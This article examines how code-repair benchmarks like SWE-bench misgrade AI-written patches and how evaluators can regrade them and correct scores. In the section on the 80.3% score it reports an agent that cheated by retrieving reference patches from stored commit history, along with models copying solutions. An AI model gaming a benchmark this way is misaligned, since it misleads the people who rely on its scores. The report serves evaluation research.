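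Xiong and colleagues tested the technique on patches from repair tools, where it rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of the 29 correct ones. It also rejected 16 (8%) of 194 correct patches written by human developers. The two results are compatible, because a technique that rejects up to about 10% of correct patches could still reject none in a sample of 29. Ten of the 16 rejected patches barely changed the program's behaviour on passing tests but made it execute different statements, for example by calling another method that did the same job.

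The reference patch for `mean(xs)` is an example. For the list `[1, 2]`, the original function executes one statement and the repaired one executes two, so the distance is 0.5. If the recorded sequence contained only this function, PATCH-SIM would reject the correct patch. Real sequences are usually much longer, so one extra `if` hardly matters, but a correct patch that reorganises the code can still change a large part of the sequence. Text matching has much the same weakness. A difference in which statements run is not enough reason to uphold a failing grade.

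### Asking a model to reason about equivalence

Ugare and Chandra, at Meta, studied whether a language model can judge equivalence just by reading the code. Their agent can search the repository and run small independent scripts, but it can't run the project or its tests. In one version it reasons freely. In the other it has to fill in a structured argument, which the paper calls semi-formal reasoning:

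1. A definition of equivalence.
2. Premises that state what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, a claim that it will pass or fail with each patch, supported by a trace through the code.
4. A counterexample if the patches differ, or a reason why none exists.
5. A conclusion that follows from the definition.

An example from Django shows why tracing the code helps. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of early years, so that the year 476 becomes "76". One used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. When the agent reasoned freely, it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. When it had to write a structured argument, it looked up the function and found that the same file defines another `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given the number 476.

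The first dataset contains 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified. In some pairs, the patches look alike but get different grades, and in others both patches pass. With Claude Opus 4.5, the structured argument raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but took nearly three times as many steps. The published percentages fit a split of 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. If that split is right, the agent recognised 93 equivalent pairs, up from 78, and 58 non-equivalent pairs, up from 55, so most of the gain came from recognising equivalence, despite the Django example.

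The second dataset compares 200 patches from one AI system with the reference patches. Half of the 200 had passed the tests and half had failed.

| What the model gets | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Repository and tests, free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Repository and tests, structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

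Text similarity reached 73% with the cut-off that worked best on these same patches. In the first two rows, the model answers in one step without seeing the tests. Ugare and Chandra give no results for an agent that explores the repository without seeing the tests, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of reading the tests from the benefit of exploring the code.

In most of the remaining mistakes, the agent stopped tracing too early, guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or noticed a difference but wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests.

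When the goal is to rescue correct patches that the tests rejected, an equivalence checker's ground truth matters more than its accuracy. Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if the evaluation and regression tests give the same results for both. This definition makes the labels objective, but it also labels every wrongly rejected patch as different from the reference. For example, a patch for pylint-4551 that draws correct diagrams without a function called `get_annotation` counts as different because it fails the tests. An agent that called the two patches equivalent would be marked wrong, so an agent with 100% accuracy would reject the correct patch too. The method is meant to predict the official grade, so it can't show that the grade was wrong.

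A reviewer could rewrite the definition to ask about behaviour that users can see, and hide the tests from the agent, but the published accuracy would not carry over to that question. Even if it did, the agent's verdict alone would be a poor reason to overturn a grade. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rejected patches behave like the reference, and that the agent makes mistakes as often as it did on the difficult pairs. It would accept 93 of the 100, but also about 154 of the other 900, so more than 60% of the patches it accepted would not behave like the reference. Newer models may do better, but the agent's argument will probably still be most useful as a source of inputs to run.

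### What to do with each result

If a checker proves that a rejected patch behaves the same as the reference patch, the reviewer should accept it, provided that the reference is correct and the proof covers every input the program should accept and everything users could notice. The reviewer should also find out why the test failed. A test that checks a hidden detail, such as a function's name, can fail even when the proof is right. If the test checked a visible result, either the proof left something out or the environment was faulty.

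If tests find no difference apart from the disputed detail, the patch is a candidate for rescue, but how strong a candidate depends on the other patches under review. Suppose that the tests find no difference for 93% of correct patches and 28% of incorrect ones, roughly as in the Java study. If a share *c* of the patches was correct to begin with, then the share of correct patches among those with no detected difference is

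0.93*c* / (0.93*c* + 0.28(1 − *c*)).

| Correct before the check | Correct among patches with no difference found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% |

For a weak system whose rejected patches are mostly wrong, this isn't enough to change a grade. The reviewer should check that the new tests reach the changed lines and catch a few deliberately broken versions of the reference. If they do, and the patch passes the original test with the disputed assertion loosened, it is reasonable to accept the patch. The record should say that the reviewer found no difference, which is weaker than a proof that the two patches behave the same.

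If tests do find another difference, the grade should stay open until someone has examined it. The reviewer should first reduce the input to the simplest one that still shows the difference, and discard it if the program was never meant to accept it. Running the unfixed code on the same input then gives a useful clue:

| Versions that agree | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed code and reference | The patch broke something that worked | The imaginary coordinate in sympy-22714 |
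| Unfixed code and new patch | The patch missed part of the bug, or the reference changed something nobody had reported | Composite values of *p* in sympy-18199 |
| None | The description may leave the result open | The impossible date in django-16667 |

If the description or an existing convention specifies the correct result and the patch gets it wrong, the reviewer should uphold the rejection. If the patch gives the required result and the reference does not, the difference is an error in the reference. If nothing specifies the correct result, more tests won't help, and the patch should go to human reviewers with the input and both results.

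## Regrading by people and by written criteria

Human reviewers can settle some cases that tests and automatic comparisons leave open, because they can read the task description and decide what it requires. But reviewers disagree too, often because they differ on what the fix has to do.

### How far reviewers agree

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches that older repair tools had written for Java programs. Five developers compared each patch with the reference patch, using the source files and the output of the failing tests. They judged whether the two patches were semantically equivalent by answering "Yes", "No" or "I don't know".

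All five gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62.4%), rejecting 95 and accepting 23. On another 37 patches, everyone who gave a definite answer said the patch was wrong. A majority agreed on all but two of the 189.

Requiring all five developers to agree is a demanding standard. If each developer independently gave the right answer 91% of the time, all five would be right on about 62% of patches, while a majority vote among three would be right on about 98%. Three real reviewers will probably do worse, because a difficult patch tends to mislead several people at once.

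Some of the disagreement came from haste. Each developer had up to an hour for about 27 patches, or roughly two minutes per patch. Le and colleagues later asked 11 developers to look again at a patch on which they had disagreed with the majority, without telling them why. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer.

The developers had to compare each patch with the reference, which is easier than deciding whether the patch fixes the reported bug. By that standard, a correct patch that behaves differently from the reference, such as the `mean(xs)` patch that returns `None`, should have received a "No".

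Agreement was much lower when reviewers also had to work out the requirements. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which three engineers each listed the requirements for five bugs, then judged 52 patches for those bugs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed about the cause of a bug and about whether a patch could include unnecessary changes, and they sometimes misread the code. When three new reviewers judged the same patches using a shared list of requirements, kappa rose to 0.66.

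But reviewers who agree can all be wrong if their shared list repeats an incidental detail of the reference patch, because they will all reject the same correct patches. For example, the sample list that Shi and colleagues print, for a variable that the program never initialised, requires the patch to set the value in the class definition. A patch that set the same value in every constructor would fail.

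### A procedure for regrading patches

1. Sample failures and passes. Draw both at random, from as many tasks as possible, and record what share of each group you drew. If reviewers reread only the failures, the score can only go up. Before drawing the sample, look for failed patches that are identical to the reference, because those failures are the grader's fault. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, found that one archive of Java patches recorded 10.7% of such copies as failing.

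2. Write the requirements before anyone reads a patch. Two people should work from the task description and the existing code, and list both what a fix must do and what it may decide for itself. A third person can then compare the list with the reference patch and strike out anything that only the reference's design would need.

3. Show the evidence in stages. Reviewers start with the description, the requirements and the repository, then read the patch without knowing who wrote it or how it was graded. Once they have recorded a verdict, show them the reference patch, the hidden tests and the log. They may change their verdict, but keep both versions. Someone who sees the reference first may treat its choices as requirements.

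4. Collect independent labels. At least two people should label each patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain, without discussing it. "Uncertain" has to be a real option, since even careful reviewers could not decide about most of the PatchDiff patches they examined. It also shouldn't count as "incorrect" later. Nafis points out that if two systems submit different unreviewed patches and the evaluator marks both wrong, the systems tie, although either could be ahead.

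5. Ask for a counterexample with every rejection. The reviewer gives an input, the result that the patch produces when run on it, the result it should have produced, and the sentence or convention that says so. A reviewer who can't supply all four should choose "uncertain". An acceptance can't have the same kind of proof, so the reviewer lists the inputs tried.

6. Settle disagreements in two rounds. Each reviewer first looks again alone, which should catch mistakes made in haste. Then they discuss the patch with a third person. If they disagree about what the code does, they can run it. If they disagree about what the description requires and can't find anything that settles it, the label stays "uncertain".

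Wu and colleagues recommend publishing the decision rules, counterexamples, disagreements and uncertain cases along with the labels. If the rules change partway through, reviewers should apply the new rules to every patch, not just the disputed ones.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, regraded 90 Django patches using seven written rules they had agreed on. They were testing AI reviewers against labels from SWE-ABS's stricter tests. They rechecked all 90 patches; if they had rechecked only those where a reviewer disagreed with the label, every correction would have made the reviewer look better. They relabeled eight patches from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test checked a detail such as a helper's name or the wording of a message. They relabeled three from correct to wrong because someone found an input that the reference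 fix handled and the patch did not.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a review in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest assessed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Apart from a small side check, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests.

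The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would for a real contribution, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests but not whether a person or a model had written them. It also asked them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

METR mixed in 47 reference patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

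The two gaps make it possible to work out the averages behind them. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the share of all patches that maintainers would merge, then

*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives an *A* of about 58% and an *M* of about 23%. So the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's summary is that they would refuse roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment.

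Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal:

- The patch did not fix the reported problem, or its fix had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, which was GPT-5's weak point.

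"Would be merged" and "is functionally correct" are different judgments. METR's maintainers rated the reference patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, yet refused nearly a third of them. A patch refused over style may still work. They could also have accepted a patch with a bug, since they lacked their usual automated checks. Regraders should therefore record the two judgments separately and count only faults in behaviour against correctness.

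METR's *Research Update* (2025) also examined whether patches were good enough to merge, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the patches.

### METR's assumption that tests never reject a good patch

METR's main analysis assumes that the tests made no false rejections, so it counts every patch that failed them as one that maintainers would refuse. METR considers this assumption fairly reasonable for two reasons. OpenAI's reviewers had already removed tasks with unfair tests from SWE-bench Verified, and when maintainers looked at 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, they found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

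OpenAI's screening is weak support, because its later audit found material flaws in at least 16% of the tasks that remained. The check of 31 patches is more direct but very small. METR took the patches from a pilot and a later check rather than at random, and even in a random sample, one task in 27 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. The maintainers were also deciding what they would merge, and they refused about 61% of the AI-written patches that had passed, so they may well have refused some correct patches among the failures for reasons of style.

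The assumption matters little for METR's main conclusion. About 42% of the patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have merged 3.7% of those, the average adjusted score would rise by about 2 points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 22. At 19%, the gap would still be about 12 points. METR's own correction also gives results similar to the main analysis. But the study provides very little evidence about how often tests reject correct patches, so it can't support a claim that this is rare.

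### Rubrics that a model applies without running code

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or unmet. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explore a repository and write a rubric, which a second model used to score patches without running them. They used the scores to pick one of the 16 patches that Qwen3-32B wrote for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The chosen patches passed on 40.6% of tasks, compared with 22.6% for random choices and 37.1% when a model simply rated each patch's correctness.

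Gerek and colleagues, who work at Faros AI, adapted this method to estimate what share of a task's requirements a patch meets, with important requirements counting for more. Faros AI sells engineering analytics, and Faros AI uses the same kind of rubric to evaluate AI models on companies' own code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The method works like this:

1. An agent receives the task description and the repository as it was before the fix, without the version history. It doesn't see the reference patch, but it gets a target number of criteria based on that patch's length. For a patch with *L* changed lines, the target is 8 + *L*/12, up to a limit of 60.
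2. The agent writes yes-or-no criteria about where the patch makes its edits, whether it does what the description asks, whether it damages anything else, and how the code should behave when run. Each criterion gets a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The agent's instructions say that any correct patch must be able to meet all of them.
3. A second model reads the description, the patch and the criteria, but not the weights, and marks each criterion. It can't open the repository or run anything.
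4. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

If the weights are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the patch misses the criterion with weight 2, it scores 7/9, or 0.78.

Gerek and colleagues compared the scores with test results for 7,291 patches from 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. If two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7 and two failing ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the passing patch scores higher in three of the four passing-failing pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

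The mean AUROC was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The rubric put every passing patch above every failing one on 109 of these tasks and did no better than chance on 35.

Rubric scores are useful for ranking patches but not accurate enough to grade them. Of the 500 reference patches, 47 scored below 0.5, so a pass mark of 0.5 would reject more than 9% of them. The rubrics were also worse at recognising solutions that differed from the reference. The mean AUROC was 0.872 when passing patches resembled the reference and 0.763 when they were written differently. Correct patches that a test rejects will often be written differently too.

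### Where rubrics and tests disagree

The rubric was fairer than the test in django-16667, where the test requires the unstated value "0-0-0". All 15 patches failed the test, although 13 of them handled the impossible date by extending Django's existing error handling. Nine of those 13 changed only the relevant file, and all nine scored 1.0 on the rubric.

A rubric can also catch errors that tests miss. The fix requested in django-14122 was to stop Django from adding a model's default sort fields to the grouping in database queries. One patch passed the tests even though it also dropped sort fields that a programmer had requested explicitly. It scored only 0.083 on the rubric. It lost points on one criterion for this real damage, but on others for not using the reference patch's method or for breakage it hadn't caused.

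Some disagreements were plain errors by the judge. In django-10914, the task was to set a new default file permission. Four patches made the same effective change as the reference and nothing else, yet the judge gave three of them 0.76 and the other 0.24.

Gerek and colleagues don't estimate how common each kind of disagreement is. Raghavendra and colleagues took passing patches that scored below 0.7 and had GPT-5 classify the criteria they failed. It classified 54% as useful, mostly because they pointed to a missed cause or edge case, and the other 46% as over-specified, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. These proportions depend on one model's classifications of another model's criteria.

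### Two objections to grading by reading

A judge that only reads a patch can miss a failure that would be obvious when the code ran. In astropy-8707, one patch scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that stopped the code from loading. Gerek and colleagues accept that their score does not show that a patch runs, and present it as a complement to tests. They add that this error was visible in the text, and that a syntax checker could have found it without a full software environment. A syntax checker would not, however, catch failures that depend on the data or the installed libraries. A high rubric score is therefore a reason to look again at a failed patch, but not enough to overturn its grade.

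The other objection is that validating a rubric against tests carries over the tests' errors. If a correct patch fails an over-strict test and the rubric rightly gives it a high score, the rubric's AUROC falls. Gerek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test labels are wrong. They claim only that the scores tend to put patches in the same order as the tests, and they suggest having people rank patches independently.

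This is a fair limit on their claim, but the labels aren't the only problem. They also used test results on 85 tasks to tune the instructions for writing rubrics, which could have taught the agent to write rubrics that match what the tests check. The mean AUROC on the other tasks was 0.838, so the method also worked on tasks not used for tuning, but the labels there come from the same kind of tests. The AUROC also leaves out the 65 tasks that no system passed, including tasks like django-16667, where a second opinion on the tests would be most valuable.

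For the weakest of the 15 systems, passing patches scored 0.480 higher than failing ones on average. For the strongest, the difference was only 0.062. Strong systems may have more correct patches among their failures, as expected from the arithmetic of false rejections, or their mistakes may be too subtle for a reader to notice. Someone would have to regrade a sample of those failures to find out.

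### Adding people or execution

People can make a rubric fairer by editing it. In the main experiment by Shi and colleagues, a model wrote a rubric for each of 50 bugs after seeing the reference patch, and engineers had to revise 44 of the rubrics. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31 rubrics and requirements tied to the reference patch from 10. A model then used the rubrics to grade 115 patches. Human reviewers had already agreed that 44 of those patches were valid.

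| Rubric | Valid patches accepted | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | 29 of 44 | 34% |
| After human editing | 41 of 44 | 7% |

The human reviewers used the same edited rubrics, which probably makes the results in the second row look better than they should. Even with these rubrics, the model accepted 22 of the 71 patches that the reviewers considered invalid.

AI reviewers can also run the code. The ones Shen and colleagues tested could search the repository and write their own tests, but they couldn't see the reference patch or the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5, at its medium effort setting, rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 26 of the 55 wrong ones. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55, the bug report may not require what the stricter test checks.

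For every model tested, nearly all rejections included a command or an input that reproduced the problem. But 18 of 27 rejections of correct patches pointed to a real defect that the reference patch shares, so a counterexample also needs a source for the expected result. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, so the experiment doesn't show how well these reviewers would recognize correct patches that had failed them.

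### What each kind of evidence costs

| Method | Cost | Evidence | How it can reject a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | About 11 minutes of working time per patch in Le and colleagues' study | Independent judgments, with counterexamples if the evaluator asks for them | Haste, or a personal idea of the requirements |
| Model with a rubric | About 25 cents per task, then half a cent per patch | A mark for each criterion, without running the code | A criterion tied to one design, or an inconsistent mark |
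| Model that runs code | 0.2 to 12 cents per patch, plus the environment | A verdict, usually with an input and its output | Blaming the patch for a defect that the reference shares |
| Existing tests | Setting up the environment, then a test run per patch | The program's actual behaviour on chosen inputs | An over-strict assertion or a faulty environment |

At Gerek and colleagues' median prices, 500 rubrics and 7,291 judgments would cost about $160. At the pace of Le and colleagues' study, collecting five opinions on each judged patch would take about 1,350 hours. The patches in that study were small and came with a reference for comparison. Writing good criteria by hand is slower still. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the maintainers who built that benchmark spent more than 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its grading as combining hidden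 tests with a rubric written by maintainers.

The practical choice for most evaluators is to have a model score the failed patches and have people read the highest-scoring ones. People should also read a random sample of the rest, because a model that scores the same change 0.76 in one patch and 0.24 in another will rank some correct patches near the bottom.

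## Reading and reporting a score when the grader makes mistakes

Regrading a sample of patches shows how often the tests reject correct patches and how often they accept incorrect ones. A reader can use those two error rates to estimate how many of a system's patches are correct. The estimate can easily be wrong, though, and no formula can show whether a system had already seen the answers.

### Correcting a resolve rate

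Suppose a share *s* of a system's patches is correct. The tests reject a share *r* of the correct patches and accept a share *a* of the incorrect ones. The patches that pass are the correct ones that the tests accept, plus the incorrect ones that they let through:

observed resolve rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*.

A hypothetical system with *s* = 0.85, *r* = 0.12 and *a* = 0.30 has an observed rate of 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.748 + 0.045 = 0.793. False rejections lower its score by 10.2 points and false acceptances raise it by 4.5, so it scores 79.3% although 85% of its patches are correct.

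To work backwards from an observed rate *p*, rewrite the equation as *p* = *a* + *s*(1 − *r* − *a*). Then

*s* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

In the example, this gives (0.793 − 0.30) / 0.58 = 0.85.

The estimate that 22.5% of Verified tasks have over-strict tests came from the same formula. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI evaluations in which a language model does the grading. The formula fails when its denominator is zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. For patches, this happens when the tests accept wrong patches as often as correct ones, and a score then gives no information about the system.

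### How sensitive the correction is

For a system that scores 79.3%, these are the corrected rates under different assumptions about the tests:

| | *a* = 10% | *a* = 30% | *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 5% | 82% | 76% | 65% |
| *r* = 12% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| *r* = 20% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| *r* = 25% | 107% | 110% | 117% |

The last row is impossible, so a false-rejection rate of 25% is inconsistent with this system's score. For a strong system, *r* affects the estimate much more than *a* does, because most of its patches are correct and *a* applies only to the incorrect ones. Near the example's values, raising *r* by one point raises the estimate by about 1.5 points, while raising *a* by one point lowers it by only 0.3 points.

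*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses the same correction in COVID-19 surveys. It warns that the correction often produces impossible values and treats the error rates as exact when they are only estimates. Suppose reviewers estimate *r* from 100 correct patches and *a* from 100 incorrect ones, and the benchmark has 500 tasks. The margin of error on the corrected rate is then about 11 points, so the true rate in the example could be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

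Someone who cares about only one system can get a better estimate from the same amount of reviewing. Instead of sampling correct and incorrect patches, the reviewers sample that system's passes and failures. If a share *w* of its passes is wrong and a share *v* of its failures is correct, then

*s* = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*v*.

In the example, *w* is 5.7% and *v* is 49.3%, which again gives 0.85. This version can't produce a value above 100%, and with 100 passes and 100 failures the margin shrinks to about 4 points. But *w* and *v* apply only to that system, so the reviewers have to estimate them again for the next one.

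### Equal systems with unequal scores

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that *r* and *a* can be measured once and reused for every system only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Test suites probably don't meet this condition, because false rejections cluster in particular tasks.

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, 20 of which have over-strict tests that reject 60% of correct patches. The tests for the other 80 make no mistakes, and no wrong patch passes anywhere. Two systems each write correct patches for 85 tasks. System A's 15 mistakes are all on sound tasks, while system B's are all on over-strict ones:

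| | Correct patches | Wrongly rejected | Score | Corrected with *r* = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85 | 12 of 20 | 73% | 83% |
| System B | 85 | 3 of 5 | 82% | 93% |

The 12% is the rate for a system that solves every task. The real rate is 14% for A and 3.5% for B. Applying the same correction to both widens the gap between their scores from nine points to about ten, when there should be no gap at all. As long as the denominator is positive, a correction with fixed rates stretches the distances between scores but can never change their ranking.

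Real systems seem to differ in this way too. Aggarwal and Hu loosened over-strict tests on SWE-bench Verified, which reshuffled the leaderboard. Two systems had been tied at 384 tasks before the change. Atlassian's Rovo Dev gained 54 tasks, and EPAM's system gained 38. If all the original and new passes were correct, the original tests had rejected 12% of Rovo Dev's correct patches and 9% of EPAM's. Some of the new passes are probably wrong, so the exact rates are doubtful, but using a single value of *r* for both systems would be hard to defend.

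### Do 30% broken tasks mean a 70% ceiling?

OpenAI reports that leading models' scores on the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score exceeds the 70% that would seem to be the legitimate maximum if, as OpenAI estimates, about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Excluding the tasks that OpenAI's agent-assisted review flagged as broken leaves 531, and excluding those that its human engineers flagged leaves 482. So the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agent-assisted review flagged, and at least 105 of those that the engineers flagged.

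The 70% ceiling would hold only if every broken task rejected every patch. Leaving out the tasks whose main fault is weak tests, the broken share is roughly 24%. If *b* is the share of tasks with faults that reject correct patches, and *g* is the chance that a system passes one anyway, a system that solves everything else scores

1 − *b*(1 − *g*).

When 24% of tasks are faulty (*b*), the maximum score is 76% only if a system passes none of them (*g* = 0). To score 80.3%, a system that solves all the other tasks must also pass about 18% of the faulty ones. A system that solves 90% of the other tasks must pass about half of the faulty ones.

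It can do that in several ways:

- **The tests are weak as well.** A description may leave out or contradict something important that the tests barely check. Reviewers in OpenAI's human audit often gave one task several labels.
- **The system guesses the detail.** An error message or function name may have only a few natural forms. If there are 175 over-strict tasks and a correct patch has a 20% chance of matching each one's demands, 35 will pass by luck.
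- **The system does more than the description asks.** A patch that also fixes related problems can satisfy a wide test.
- **The system looks up the fix.** Liu and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-Bench Pro attempts with the default settings. It cheated in 19 of them, mostly by finding the reference patch in the project's stored history. It resolved 65% of its attempts this way, compared with 50% once they removed that history and blocked the internet. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from commit histories.
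- **The model remembers the fix from training.**

The 80.3% score is therefore compatible with OpenAI's audit, but it also means that some of those 587 passes are weak evidence of coding skill.

### When a model remembers the fix

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its tasks come from public projects. The most direct evidence that contamination helps models pass over-strict tests comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, including django-14725, where the tests require the `edit_only` parameter. Its written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

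This is much better evidence than the pass alone, because a lucky guess wouldn't come with a version number. OpenAI doesn't give similar evidence for the other 30 tasks, so some of those passes could have been guesses or reasonable inferences from the code.

OpenAI also looked for memorised answers more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to draw task details out of three other models. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples before publication. The results included:

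- GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for django-11451, including an early return when the username or password is missing, after seeing a short piece of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that the fix for astropy-13236 changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received little more than the task number for django-11099, the username bug, and produced the merged pattern `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

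In the Gemini example, OpenAI asked for the exact bug report as well as the fix. The model's version of the report recommends the pattern from the merged fix, but the real report suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The model had apparently learned the developer's fix better than the bug report.

The probes show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. Recalling a fix under persistent questioning also doesn't prove that a model uses it when solving the task normally. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence of such use, because GPT-5.2 recalled the name during an ordinary attempt.

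Over-strict tests make this kind of memory unusually valuable. On a fair task, a good programmer who has never seen the fix can still pass. On an over-strict task, that programmer lacks a detail that an exposed model may remember. Suppose two systems both write correct patches for 80% of tasks, and 20% of the tasks have over-strict tests. One system matches the hidden details 10% of the time by guessing, while the other remembers them 60% of the time:

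| | Sound tasks passed | Over-strict tasks passed | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 64% of the benchmark | 1.6% | 65.6% |
| Exposure | 64% of the benchmark | 9.6% | 73.6% |

The eight-point lead comes entirely from knowing what the developer happened to choose. In general, the lead is *s* × *b* × the difference in *g*, so fairer tests reduce it even if the models' training data stays the same. If one system's lead over another is much larger on the over-strict tasks than on the sound ones, recall is a plausible explanation. This rough check can't rule out contamination, because a memorised fix helps on sound tasks too.

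### Safety decisions and two withdrawn recommendations

Coding scores can affect safety decisions as well as advertising. OpenAI uses capability evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and distort research priorities.

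False rejections lower a model's score, which can delay safeguards. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model can solve 80% of a set of tasks. The hypothetical system from the beginning of this section solves 85% but scores 79.3%, so the company would add them too late. False acceptances and memorised answers raise the score. They could trigger safeguards early, which is a smaller problem, or persuade a company to trust the model with code that nobody will check. The second risk is serious because project maintainers would refuse many of the patches that pass.

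When testing for a dangerous capability, it makes sense to compare the upper end of the corrected range with the threshold. The lower end is safer to use when deciding whether to rely on the model's work. OpenAI doesn't say that a faulty coding score has changed any safety decision, and such decisions normally draw on many kinds of evidence.

Grading errors can also make progress seem to stall while models continue to improve, because many of the tasks that models still fail may have unfair tests. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began its first audit by asking whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

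In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, Gabor warned against the switch in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. OpenAI retracted its advice in July after its own audit.

The February advice had some basis, since OpenAI's probes found less contamination in Pro and no model reproduced a whole reference patch. But OpenAI hadn't yet done a comparable audit of Pro's tests. Wu and colleagues warn against treating contamination and test quality as one problem, because a new task can have weak tests, and a model may have memorised the solution to a task with excellent tests.

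### Training on faulty grades

A developer who discovers a bad test can reinterpret a published score, but a model trained on that test's results has already learned from them. In reinforcement learning for code, a patch usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, so a false rejection penalises the model for a correct patch.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests reject correct patches in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two language models judged every assertion in the evaluation tests. For each suspicious assertion, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the bug report but differed from the reference patch in the detail the assertion checked. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected such a patch when run. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty.

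In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small Qwen model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that all 8 assertions from never-solved tasks required something unstated, but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks did. The 20% figure may therefore be too high, which would make the real gap larger.

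Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, but the bad tests this removes are mostly harmless. The training method, GRPO, rewards attempts relative to one another, as SWE-RL's did, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks in the sample, but only 4% of the groups of attempts in which the model learned anything from a faulty task.

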